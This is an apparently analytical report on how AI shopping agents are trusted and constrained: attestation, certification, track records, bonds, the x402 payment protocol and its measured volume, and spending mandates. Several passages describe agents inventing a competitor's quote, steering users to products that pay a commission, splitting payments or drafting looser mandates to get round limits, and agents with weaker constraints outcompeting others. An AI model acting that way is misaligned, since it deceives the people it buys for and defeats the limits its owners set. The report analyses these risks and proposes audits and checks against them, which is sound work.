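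The ratio in this example is 90% divided by 30%. A certificate helps constrained agents only to the extent that it is harder for maximizers to get. Even in the best conditions, it would have to be more than twice as common among constrained agents as among maximizers, and more than 11 times as common when constrained agents are one in ten.

### Attestation of the model and its instructions

Attestation shows which software an agent is running. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) proposes one version, the Agentic JSON Web Token (Agentic JWT). It extends OAuth 2.0, the common standard that lets one application use a person's account on another without the password.

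The operator first registers an "agent checksum" with an authorization server, which grants access. The checksum is a hash of the agent's standing instructions, tools and model settings. When the agent needs access, a small library inside the operator's software computes the hash again and sends it to the server. If the hashes match, the server issues a token that lasts five minutes in the draft's example. Otherwise it refuses.

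The server can also check where the agent is in an approved sequence of steps. An agent that asks to perform step three must list the required earlier steps, including any human approval, as complete.

With this system, the roaster could learn that the café's agent still has the instructions its operator registered, but not whether those instructions tell it to deal honestly. Goswami explicitly excludes the safety of language models and their unpredictable output. The check also comes too early to catch a hijacking, because malicious text on a web page reaches the agent while it works and leaves the registered instructions unchanged. The library that computes the hash runs on the operator's side, which also supplies the list of completed steps. A dishonest operator might alter the library to send the registered hash while running a different agent, unless something outside the operator's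 control verifies the library.

Secure hardware could close that last gap. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes a hardware-anchored proof that an agent is running an authorized model and policy, without revealing sensitive data, and allows for a fresh proof when the agent acts. *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), a draft posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would add claims about the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the origin of its training data.

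Claims about the weights bear more directly on the agent's disposition than a hash of its instructions does, but somebody still has to find out how a model with those weights behaves. Attestation can then link those findings to the agent in the deal. Ethereum's *ERC-8273*, a proposed standard for recording attestations on a blockchain, specifies how to issue and look up an attestation, but not how the attestor should evaluate the agent.

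None of these proposals requires a trading partner to demand anything. Internet-Drafts are works in progress that lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and Goswami's was set to expire on July 4, 2026. AP2 requires proof that the agent holds the right key, but not of which model is using it.

### Certification and its history on the web

A certificate is someone's signed judgment that an agent has certain properties. One standard for certifying AI agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025. Auditors review a vendor's safeguards in areas such as security, reliability and data protection, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The company also works on insurance for agents, so it has more reason than most certifiers to care whether the audits predict losses.

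An audit of this kind covers the product as the vendor supplies it. Chan and colleagues would instead attach certificates to an *agent instance*, which is one running copy with its own user, tools and memory. Two cafés could buy the same certified agent, and one could tell its copy to bargain fairly while the other tells its copy to get the lowest price by any means. A certificate about future behavior can also become outdated as the agent runs, so someone must be able to revoke it.

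Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. They propose narrower claims, such as which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy its user has given it, and whether it deletes confidential information after a deal. If an agent were certified to reliably delete such information, the roaster could show it his price list and might make a deal he would otherwise refuse.

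They also suggest that a user might want her agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself, since a stronger one could be better at hijacking it. A seller could then lose business because its agent was more capable than the buyer's.

The record of website certification is discouraging. TRUSTe, now TrustARC, sold privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their policies. Chan and colleagues report that it often did not verify them, and that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Presumably, sites with more to hide had more to gain from a seal. If maximizers were more likely than constrained agents to hold a certificate, *p*/*q* would be below 1, and relying on the certificate would make constrained agents worse off.

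AIUC-1 is voluntary, and neither AP2 nor UCP requires it for a purchase, but a corporate customer can still write it into a contract. Chan and colleagues expect the strongest demand for certification in government and in regulated fields such as health care, where software often already has to meet quality standards. Most of those customers would be checking an agent they plan to use themselves, which is easier to arrange than checking a stranger's agent during a sale.

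### Track records

A marketplace's reputation system can log whether an agent paid, kept its promises or ended up in disputes, and later partners can consult the log. Such a record can raise the price a seller gets. In an experiment on eBay, Resnick and colleagues (2006) sold matched lots of vintage postcards under an established seller's name and under new names, and buyers paid about 8% more to the established seller.

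Reputation also makes honesty pay for agents that have no disposition toward it. Suppose that in Gauthier's game a single act of cheating ends all cooperation, so the cheat gets 1 today and 1/3 in each later deal. An honest agent gets 2/3 every time. If *d* is the chance that each deal leads to another, honesty pays at least as well when

(2/3)/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1 + (*d*/3)/(1 − *d*),

which works out to *d* ≥ 1/2. A flexible maximizer that expects more business than that will keep its promises, at least until its last deal.

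The roaster may not care why the café's agent reorders as promised. But if trading partners settle for track records, their demand for good behavior won't favor agents that follow constraints for their own sake, because a maximizer with enough future business at stake can build a good record just as easily.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. After 300 deals without a broken promise, the agent's true rate of broken promises could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence and assuming the deals were independent and alike. They may not be alike if the agent is waiting for a large order before it cheats. The operator might also have replaced the model recently, in which case most of the record comes from a different agent.

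Cheaters can also start again under a new name. Chan and colleagues describe a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through many fake accounts. One defense they propose is *identity binding*, which ties an agent to a legally recognized person or company. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only if something went wrong. AP2's closest equivalent to a reputation requirement is its curated list of approved participants.

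### Bonds, escrow and insurance

A bond is money that an agent's operator loses if the agent breaks the agreement. It deters a maximizer if

bond × chance of being caught > gain from cheating.

The café's agent would gain $500 by taking the discount on a $5,000 order and never reordering. If the roaster has a 50% chance of proving the breach, the bond must exceed $1,000 to deter this. A smaller chance of proof requires a larger bond, and an operator with many deals open at once would have a lot of money tied up in bonds.

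With escrow, a third party holds the payment until both sides have done what they agreed to do. Chan and colleagues count escrow as a commitment device, along with legal contracts and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money when set conditions are met. The escrow holder or the program checks only those conditions. A smart contract can confirm that a second order arrived, but it needs a trustworthy source of outside information to establish whether the beans were stale. Neither bonds nor escrow would help much if the roaster never discovered that the rival's quote was invented.

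Insurance compensates the victim when other precautions fail. In Gauthier's model, a policy that covered the whole loss would raise the victim's payoff from 0 to 1/3, the same as if no deal had taken place. Ignoring premiums, *p*/*q* would then only have to exceed 2, however rare constrained agents were. Without insurance, it would have to exceed 11 if they made up a tenth of the population. Full compensation would therefore be most valuable in a young market where nobody can tell agents apart.

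An insurer also has its own money at stake when it judges an agent, unlike a certifier who collects the fee either way. To set a premium, it would want data on how often such agents fail. Chan and colleagues suggest using records from systems in which people review an agent's actions and reject the bad ones. There can't be many years of claims to learn from yet. And a policy shows that the victim can expect payment, not that the agent is honest.

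Compensation can also make people careless. Chan and colleagues raise this problem for *rollbacks*, systems that undo an agent's actions. If a bad purchase were easy to undo, developers would have less reason to prevent it and users less reason to supervise. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users premiums or deductibles for access to rollbacks. Neither AP2 nor UCP requires an agent to carry insurance or post a bond, and a consumer who pays by card can already request a chargeback.

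### Where behavior would fit into the protocols

The main proposals for agent credentials cover only identity and authority. South also led *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which proposes a way for a third party to check whom an agent acts for and which specific actions it has permission to take. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes the method as an extension of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "sign in with" buttons. The café's agent would pass these checks even though it invented the rival's quote.

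Another draft posted to the IETF treats identity, authorization, attestation, evidence and trust as separate layers. A payment specification can then cover the first two and leave the rest to someone else.

Verifiable Intent may do this. Pico (2026) reports in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* that section 9.2 of the specification reserves a place for an `agent_attestation`, and that a companion document identifies behavioral trust as a gap. Pico's post promotes a product meant to fill that gap, so it is not a neutral source on how much the gap matters. The overview Mastercard publishes with the specification lists what is in and out of scope, and neither list mentions the agent's behavior. The improvement Mastercard has announced, closer integration with verifiable credentials, also concerns authority, because it would make the user's authorization more explicit and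 portable.

A reserved field would let a network require an attestation later without redesigning the credential, although someone would still have to decide which attestations to accept.

Tools for dealing with bad behavior after the fact are less developed. Chan and colleagues propose letting agents file incident reports about other agents, which would help with agents that run on private computers, where no provider monitors them. Someone would have to filter out false reports, since a dishonest agent could file them against its competitors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that agent infrastructure is less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behavior.

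In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should build the limit into the agent itself, so that it refuses illegal actions even when its user orders them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. They also argue that governments should require law-following at least for agents in high-stakes roles, such as those that exercise state power.

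A law-following café agent would not fix prices with its competitors, and it would not invent a rival's quote where that amounts to fraud. But unless every agent on the market had to be law-following, the roaster would still need some way to tell it from a henchman that would break the law for the café. The law also permits much bluffing, such as about the most a buyer will pay. A roaster who wanted a partner that never bluffs would have to ask for more than obedience to the law.

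## The case that agents will trade without any such requirement

The coffee roaster wanted assurances because he gave his discount before the café had kept its side of the deal. Most sellers take no such risk. If a seller receives full, irreversible payment before delivering, the agent's permissions and character are mostly its owner's problem. Skeptics therefore doubt that a general demand for mandates or guarantees will ever form, especially since sellers would have to do much of the enforcing and would rather make the sale.

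### Why a seller might prefer an agent without limits

Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $100 that cost it $80. It earns $20 if the payment stands and loses $80 if a bank reverses the payment after the lamp has shipped. If *r* is the chance of a reversal, the sale is worth making when

(1 − *r*) × $20 > *r* × $80,

which means whenever *r* is below 20%. A shop that turned away every agent without a mandate would be refusing good business unless at least one in five of those orders went bad. A shop that earned only $2 on the lamp would have to be more careful, since its threshold is 2%. But if payments are final, *r* is zero and both shops should take every order.

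Limits can also reduce a shop's sales. An agent with a $90 cap can't buy a lamp that costs more than that, even if its owner's account could cover two. The cap mainly protects the owner. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase recommends spending limits on the buyer's side in its advice to developers who build agent payments. It explains that most such payments are final, so sellers face no chargebacks and buyers have to be careful about whom they pay.

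A buyer whose agent spends $900 on a laptop may want the right to dispute the charge, and a shop that accepts only final payments could lose her to one that takes cards. Once a bank can reverse the payment, the shop again has reason to want evidence of what she authorized. Even OwlTing, a payments company that markets final settlement to merchants as a way to cut chargebacks, advises them to request extra verification in high-risk cases.

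### Paying by x402

Agents can already buy things without proving any authority. The most widely used way is x402, an open protocol that launched in May 2025 and grew out of work at Coinbase. It is named after 402 "Payment Required", a code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s for online payments. The code went almost unused because there was no cheap way to charge tiny amounts. Agents using x402 pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. The stablecoin is nearly always USDC, which is worth a dollar.

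Take an agent that needs some market data priced at one cent. With the figures from the example in x402's specification, and in the order that Coinbase describes, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests the data from a server, as any program would.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms: the price (10,000 units of USDC, or one cent), the blockchain to use, the seller's wallet address and a time limit of 60 seconds.
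3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization that names the payer, the payee and the amount. It is valid for 65 seconds and includes a random number so that nobody can use it twice. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
4. The server passes the authorization to a *facilitator*, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. If the checks succeed, the server prepares the data.
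6. The facilitator submits the transfer and pays the blockchain's fee. The cent usually reaches the seller's wallet in about a second.
7. The server sends the data, together with a reference to the payment.

x402's *Exact* recommends this fixed-price version when the seller knows the charge in advance. In another version, the agent signs for a maximum and the seller charges the actual cost. This suits services like text generation, where the cost depends on the length of the answer.

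The facilitator makes six checks. It confirms that the signature is valid, that the wallet has enough money, that the amount covers the price, that the authorization is still in force, that its details match the seller's terms, and that a simulated transfer works. None of these concerns the agent's authority. The specification lists "client-side budget management" as out of scope.

The seller therefore learns that someone with the wallet's key signed a one-cent payment and that the wallet had the money. It doesn't learn who owns the wallet, whether the owner wanted the data, or even whether the buyer is an AI agent. Cloudflare tells developers that a buyer needs only a crypto wallet, with no account or credentials. Like a closed payment mandate, the signed authorization fixes one payee and one amount, but there is no open mandate to show what the owner allowed. In *Who's Actually Paying?*,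 an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) observes that x402 wasn't built to establish who is responsible for a payment. Owners can declare their agents' wallets in public registries, but most don't.

In these purchases, the agent has more reason to check the seller than the seller has to check the agent. The agent pays before it sees the data and has no chargeback if the data is useless. Coinbase runs a catalog of services that accept x402, and it warns buyers not to treat a listing as an endorsement. The warning is sensible. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that only 474 of the 910 web hosts that the catalog advertised for payment on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, still answered with a request for payment.

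Coinbase's facilitator still screens both wallets against US sanctions lists and other risk signals, and it blocks suspicious payments before any money moves. A seller that uses this facilitator therefore turns some agents away. But the screening doesn't check what the wallet's owner allowed the agent to do, and anyone can run a different facilitator.

Sellers could also add mandates to x402. The protocol lets a server attach extra fields to its terms, and AP2 offers sample code for an agent that pays by x402 while its user is absent. That removes a technical obstacle, but it doesn't give a seller of one-cent data any reason to ask for a mandate. The x402 specification suggests a milder approach, in which sellers give discounts to buyers who verify their identity, while unverified agents could still buy at a higher price.

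### Other payment systems for machines

In March 2026 Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol, which also uses code 402. According to Dune, a blockchain-data company that sells through it, an agent can open a "session" by authorizing a spending limit, then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. The seller can see that limit, but it is only the amount the agent has committed to the session, and the owner may have allowed the agent to spend far more or far less.

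The same protocol works with Bitcoin and, through an addition by Visa, with cards. Circle's *What is x402?* describes Nanopayments, a service for x402 sellers that lets buyers avoid the blockchain's fees.

Card companies are backing these systems as well as mandates. The group that now governs x402 has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe and Google, according to the Linux Foundation, which hosts it. Google and Mastercard may expect to need both, with mandates for shopping and payments without mandates for data.

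### How much agents buy this way

Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, cites the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis in reporting 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September 2026. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which covers the same research, 87% of the payments were between 0.01 and 10 cents, and the most common purchase was the use of a language model.

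Many of these payments were not purchases. Because the facilitator pays the blockchain's fee, anyone can send money back and forth between their own wallets almost for free. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went around a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked, for instance because the same unusual source had funded both. Some of those could be a company's legitimate internal transfers, but they aren't evidence of customers. The remaining 15% went to recipients with no visible link to the payer.

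Hodge tried to separate AI agents from other software. He first removed payments from a wallet to itself, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which eliminated about half of the money. He then applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million. The loose test counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money under the strict test and 7.5% under the loose one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million since May 2025. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price fails both tests.

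Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarizes research that Visa paid for, gives a third estimate. It excludes only the test payments and self-dealing that the researchers could identify.

| Count | Period and coverage | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not given in the summary | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base only | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million to independent sellers, of which $188,000 demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's catalog |
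| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | $52.7 million | $25.6 million in likely commerce, of which $0.15 to $1.9 million appears to come from agents |

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger figure, but it counts every payment in August that used the same kind of signature, whether or not the payment involved x402. A single service for moving dollars between blockchains accounted for 88% of that total. In late 2025, much of the activity that Hodge measured was speculation, including the creation of joke cryptocurrencies.

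The Machine Payments Protocol is smaller still. It handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa. Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over one Black Friday weekend, about ten times Hodge's highest estimate for agents' x402 purchases since x402 launched.

These figures show that thousands of sellers will accept a cent from any wallet, which partly supports the skeptics, but they are poor evidence of how a shop would handle a $199 order. The median seller that Bitquery found on Base took in $2.50 in August, too little to justify building an authorization check. The skeptics' case would be much stronger if sellers of more valuable things adopted x402 and still asked for nothing beyond payment.

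### What happens when purchases get larger

Visa expects purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, to stay mostly on cards, and stablecoins to handle the small payments that programs make to each other. Visa has an interest in this forecast because it earns its money from cards, but the arithmetic supports it for the smallest payments, since a fixed card fee of a few cents would exceed the price of a one-cent sale.

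Bitquery did find some larger purchases on Base. A checkout service there holds the buyer's money in escrow until the seller collects it, and allows refunds. In August, one payment processor used the service for about 165,000 payments at one of its rates, averaging $32 each. So when the amounts grew from cents to tens of dollars, some merchants brought back some of the protections that cards provide.

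Of the 168,506 payments that buyers authorized through the service, only 109 were cancelled and 70 refunded. The records don't show how many of the buyers were agents, and merchants may have settled some complaints privately. Still, neither escrow nor refunds require the seller to know anything about an agent's authority. The draft standard *x402-refund-receipt* (2026) would add a formal record of whether a refund was full, partial or refused, including refunds after a seller discovers fraud or a sanctions problem. That record would document what happened after the payment without restricting the agent's spending.

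Whether disputes create demand for mandates depends on what people dispute. If a lamp never arrives, the buyer needs proof of the order and the seller needs proof of delivery, and the agent's permission doesn't matter. If the buyer objects that she never allowed her agent to buy a lamp, a mandate is the best evidence either side could have. When the payment is final, that complaint is between her and whoever supplied the agent. But a card payment can be reversed, so the complaint can cost the seller or the bank money, which gives them a reason to ask for the mandate in advance.

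Long chains of agents make this harder. A research agent might pay a data agent, which pays three sources, one of which delivers nothing. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Become the Next Payments Customer* (2026) points out that such layers make payments difficult to reconcile when one part fails, and Visa sees no settled way to unwind them. Companies in the middle of a chain might come to want proof of who authorized what, but when each payment is only a few cents, writing off the loss would usually be cheaper.

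### Limits that the seller never sees

An owner can limit her agent's spending without the seller's help. Coinbase's software can cap each payment, cap the total over a period, and restrict which wallets the agent may pay. These limits resemble the amount range, budget and payee list of an AP2 mandate, but the owner's wallet software enforces them.

Suppose a user lets her agent spend up to ten cents per payment and $5 a day, and it has already spent $4.95. If a seller asks for eight cents, the software won't sign the payment, and the seller can't tell whether the agent hit a limit or chose not to buy. Coinbase's software sets aside the money before sending each payment and keeps it set aside if the result is unclear, so the agent errs toward spending too little.

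Owners have simpler ways to limit an agent's losses. An agent whose wallet holds $20 can't lose more than $20. The owner can also use a card with its own limit. Nevermined, for example, lets people enroll a card, set spending limits and have agents charge it through x402. Fireblocks sells similar controls to companies.

This may be the skeptics' best argument. If most owners used such tools, nearly every agent in the market would be bounded, though no trading partner had demanded it. Sellers wouldn't need to ask about the cap either, because any payment that goes through is already within it.

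Private limits have gaps. A cap works only if the agent can't get around it. In x402's sample code, the buyer's program loads the wallet's private key and sets no limit, so the wallet's balance is the only cap. Coinbase's spending controls are available in only one programming language, TypeScript. Even an agent that stays within a $5 daily cap can waste up to $1,825 a year on useless data.

A limit inside the owner's software is also poor evidence for anyone else. If she told her wallet to pay only one shop and a bug let another payment through, her bank would have only her word that she had set the limit. By contrast, the bank that issues a card knows and enforces any limit on the card itself. But that bank is also a counterparty to every payment the agent makes. If banks issued agents only cards with limits, proof of authority would become a condition of payment even if no shop asked for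 it.

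## The case that flexible maximizers will meet the requirements and still win

Even if every bank limits what agents can charge and every shop asks for a mandate, an agent that serves its operator at the shopper's expense could comply, because a mandate restricts what the agent can buy without changing its goal. On this view, flexible maximizers will pass the same checks as other agents and then gain more from the choices the checks leave open.

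### The same limits with different aims

Let *F* be the set of all purchases an agent could make, and let *U*(*x*) be the value of purchase *x* by the agent's own standard. Without a mandate, a flexible maximizer picks

the *x* in *F* with the highest *U*(*x*).

If the mandate permits only the purchases in a set *M*, the agent picks

the *x* in both *F* and *M* with the highest *U*(*x*).

The agent now chooses from a smaller set, but it still maximizes the same *U*. If *U* is the commission that the agent's operator earns, the agent will pick the permitted purchase that pays the most commission.

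Take Mastercard's example of a request for a racket and some balls, and suppose the user is a beginner who has not listed particular products. Software then enforces only the choice of shop and the $300 limit. Suppose also that the operator earns 2% on a beginner's racket, 8% on an expert's racket or on shoes, and nothing on balls. With hypothetical prices, the agent could try these carts:

| Cart | Total | Passes the checks? | Commission |
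|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's racket ($140) and three cans of balls ($15) | $155 | Yes | $2.80 |
| Expert's racket ($280) and three cans of balls ($15) | $295 | Yes | $22.40 |
| Two pairs of tennis shoes | $290 | Yes | $23.20 |
| Expert's racket ($280) and five cans of balls ($25) | $305 | No | None |

A faithful agent would buy the beginner's racket, but a commission-seeking agent buys the expert's racket because it earns the operator eight times as much. The shoes would earn slightly more, but the user would return them and the operator would probably lose the commission. The commission-seeking agent therefore does best by choosing a product that is bad for the user but not bad enough for her to return.

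AP2's documentation says only that in such cases enforced limits bound the worst outcome, even if the model chooses badly. Here, the user can't lose more than $300. But she has spent $140 more than she needed to on a racket that doesn't suit her, and her signed mandate is evidence that she allowed the purchase.

The model may be obeying its operator, who might have told it to favor products that pay well. Many models seem willing to do this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models, after mild encouragement, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

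AI assistants can also steer people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had people choose e-books, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored. Liu (2026) reports in *TourMart* that sponsored books made up 22.4% of choices under ordinary search, about what chance would produce, and 61.2% when people shopped through an AI assistant. Most of them did not notice the steering. These shoppers still made the final choice themselves, whereas an agent that buys without asking its user doesn't have to persuade her.

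### What one more dollar of authority is worth

Economists call the value of slightly relaxing a limit its *shadow price*. If *V*(*B*) is the best result the agent can get with a spending cap of *B*, measured by its own standard, then the shadow price of raising the cap by Δ*B* is

[*V*(*B* + Δ*B*) − *V*(*B*)] / Δ*B*.

Suppose the shop also sells a $320 racket that pays an 8% commission, or $25.60. Raising the cap by $35, to $335, would make room for this racket and three cans of balls. The commission-seeking agent would then earn its operator another $3.20, or about 9 cents per extra dollar of authority. The faithful agent would still spend $155, so the shadow price of its cap is zero.

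A positive shadow price doesn't prove that an agent is disloyal. If the beginner's racket cost $290, the faithful agent could no longer afford three cans of balls, so it would also benefit from a higher cap. But the shadow price indicates how much trouble a flexible maximizer would take to get around a limit. A human shop assistant might not bother for $3.20, but software can try with almost no effort, and with thousands of customers.

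An agent can get around a per-payment limit by splitting a purchase. AP2's amount range applies to each payment separately, so limiting the total requires a budget as well. Suppose a company lets its agent pay up to $300 at a time, on demand, and sets neither a budget nor a maximum number of payments. The agent could split a $900 order into three payments of $300, and each would pass. A $300 budget would stop the second payment. A list of required items would also make splitting harder, because AP2's item check requires everything on the list to be in one cart.

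An agent could also seek a looser mandate from the start. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate, and the trusted surface shows it to the user for approval. The agent could propose a $350 cap "in case prices go up" and leave out the list of items. The user might well approve it, because people usually approve what they must to complete a purchase.

The agent's questions can shape the mandate too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a platform that asks users about a feature on which a sponsored product excels, but not about one they value more. Even if a user answers truthfully and the recommender follows her answers, it can pick the wrong product. For example, an agent buying a tennis racket might ask whether she wants a light frame but not how often she plays. The paper tests this with synthetic shoppers, so it does not establish how much real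 people lose. If biased questioning happened before the user signed the mandate, the mandate would contain the bias and every later check would enforce it.

An agent can exploit vague terms without any trick. "Some balls" could mean one can or ten, and no payment software can check whether a racket is "suitable", so the agent can choose whichever reading benefits it most.

### Under the card limit but beyond the approval

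Corporate cards have a similar gap, even when the agent works only for the company. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller, that purchase is within the card's spending limit but outside the approval.

Suppose the company has approved an $8,000 software renewal, the card's limit is $10,000, and a rival supplier offers similar software for $6,500. The card would accept the cheaper purchase, and the agent would save $1,500 by sending company data to a supplier that nobody has vetted. If the agent's goal is to cut costs, the purchase achieves it, and its employer may share that goal. An agent disposed to follow constraints would ask before switching suppliers.

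A card limit caps how much an agent may spend, but its authority to buy also depends on the supplier, the purpose and who has signed off. A list of allowed payees would block a payment to an unapproved supplier, but it wouldn't stop the agent from renewing a contract with an approved supplier for a project the company has canceled.

In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers required a human check on outgoing payments, either two approvals or a confirming callback. Such a check would probably catch the new supplier, but applying it to every small purchase would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

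### Why competition might favor agents with fewer scruples

None of this shows that flexible maximizers will outcompete other agents. For that to happen, their advantage has to affect which agents people build and use. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. AI agents could meet all three, since companies will customize them differently and copy the designs that do well. Some companies will tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones will tell them not to get caught breaking it. Hendrycks expects the agents with weaker constraints to do better in general because they "have more options". Such an agent may rarely break the law, but it can when doing so is useful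 and unlikely to be discovered.

The mathematics of mandates supports part of this argument. Suppose a flexible maximizer and a constraint-following agent have the same goal and the same mandate. The maximizer can choose any feasible purchase that the mandate permits, while the constraint-following agent can choose only those that its own rules also allow. The best option in a larger set is never worse than the best option in a smaller set inside it, so the flexible maximizer does at least as well.

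Even a small advantage could add up. Suppose 10% of agents are flexible maximizers, they earn 2% more per round than the rest, and operators copy each type in proportion to its earnings. The ratio of flexible to constrained agents then grows by 2% each round, and flexible maximizers make up half the population after about 111 rounds. If a round were a week, that would take just over two years.

This is an argument about what might happen, not a finding about any market. Hendrycks describes the competition between strict and lax agents in a story he calls hypothetical and far from certain. The comparison of sets also depends on everyone treating the two kinds of agent alike. In Gauthier's model, trading partners who can recognize a constrained maximizer offer it deals they refuse to others. Each kind of agent then has its own *F*, and the flexible maximizer may have fewer options.

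It also matters who chooses the agent. An operator that sees $22.40 instead of $2.80 has a reason to copy the commission-seeking design, although users who realize what happened have a reason to leave. Hendrycks allows for this, noting that an agent can spread even if it only appears useful. He does not think the outcome is inevitable. He suggests giving agents better motivations, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation, and he accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition altogether.

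### How far better checks could narrow the gap

Users can leave an agent much less room to steer them by stating their limits more precisely. Suppose the tennis player lists three beginner's rackets, priced at $130, $140 and $155, and three cans of a particular brand of balls. AP2's item check would reject the expert's racket, and Verifiable Intent can also bind a purchase to a list of items. If the $140 racket suits her best, the commission-seeking agent can now make her overpay by at most $15, down from $140. But if the agent drafts the list, it has the same incentive to steer her at that stage, so a list from a coach or a consumer magazine would be safer.

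Some limits could depend on evidence that the agent doesn't control. Borthwick's draft would let a mandate require a signed statement from an outside party, for instance that a stock exchange is open, and the verifier could not accept the agent's own claim instead. A similar constraint could require a shop to certify what commission it is paying.

Software could also learn when to stop and ask. Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple model on each person's judgments about whether an agent should buy, confirm first or do nothing. After 30 to 40 judgments, its predictions of that person's other answers scored a median of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This beat every combination of prompt and language model they tried. But individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, and what the model learned from clothing did not carry over to hotels. A flexible maximizer could also look for purchases that the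 model wrongly approves, which an ordinary test would not measure.

Audits can detect steering that no single purchase reveals. In Liu's method, a simulated traveler considers the same trip twice, once after a message from an agent that knows it earns commission and once after a plain factual description. The commission-aware message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points with one language model playing the traveler, and by 3.50 points with another. Liu used trips that the traveler was close to accepting or rejecting, so the effect on an average trip would probably be smaller. An auditor could test a shopping agent by sending it the same racket request with and without a commission and comparing the carts.

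The penalty would have to be large if audits were rare. The commission-seeking agent gains $19.60 on each steered racket, so with a 1% chance of detection the fine would have to exceed $1,960 per purchase. That is more realistic than it sounds, because one audit could expose the same pattern in thousands of purchases.

Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by adding instructions to their prompts. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four such additions, and the most effective cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. This is encouraging for today's assistants, which had been nudged only gently toward the sponsored product. The added instructions work because the models defer to the user when she objects, and a determined flexible maximizer might not.

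Repeat dealing gives the operator a reason to behave even without an audit. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the user returns after each purchase, unless she notices that the agent steered her, in which case she leaves for good. An honest operator can expect $2.80 / 0.05 = $56 from her in total. If *q* is the chance that she notices each time, a steering operator can expect

$22.40 / [1 − 0.95 × (1 − *q*)].

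This is less than $56 only when *q* is above about 37%. Most people in the e-book experiment noticed nothing, so *q* may not get that high in consumer shopping. It is much more likely to at a company that compares its agent's invoices with market prices every month.

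## What payment networks, marketplaces and shops require today

As far as their public documents show, neither Visa nor Mastercard requires every agent to prove what its user authorized. Both identify agents that register with them, but participation is optional for agents and shops. Marketplaces make the strictest demands. Some require agents to identify themselves or leave the last step to a person, and some ban agents. So far, the skeptics are right that spending mandates aren't generally required, but they are wrong to expect sellers to accept any agent that can pay.

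The table sorts the main requirements by how binding they are. A mandatory requirement applies to every agent that wants to buy, an opt-in one applies only to those who have joined a scheme, and an offered one is a setting users can switch on.

| Who asks | What they ask for | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European payment law | Two independent proofs from the payer | The user's identity and approval | Mandatory, with exemptions |
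| Amazon | That an agent identify itself and stop when asked | Identity | Mandatory, in Amazon's view |
| eBay | A person's review of each order, unless eBay has given permission | Authority | Mandatory under its terms |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Registration and signed web requests | Identity | Opt-in |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registration and a payment token tied to the agent | Identity | Opt-in |
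| Shops and platforms that both list AP2 mandates under UCP | A signed mandate | Authority | Opt-in |
| Mastercard's virtual card for agents | A spending cap, a list of stores or approval before checkout | Authority | Offered to the cardholder |

No row asks for a behavioral guarantee. The vetting that Visa does before it registers an agent comes closest.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Shops filter out bots that copy prices and test stolen card numbers, but the same filters can block an agent acting for a real customer. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops distinguish these agents from malicious bots. It developed the protocol with Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Visa (2025) cited a rise of more than 4,700% in AI-driven traffic to US retail sites over the previous year. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI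 shopping boom* points out that much of that traffic was browsing.

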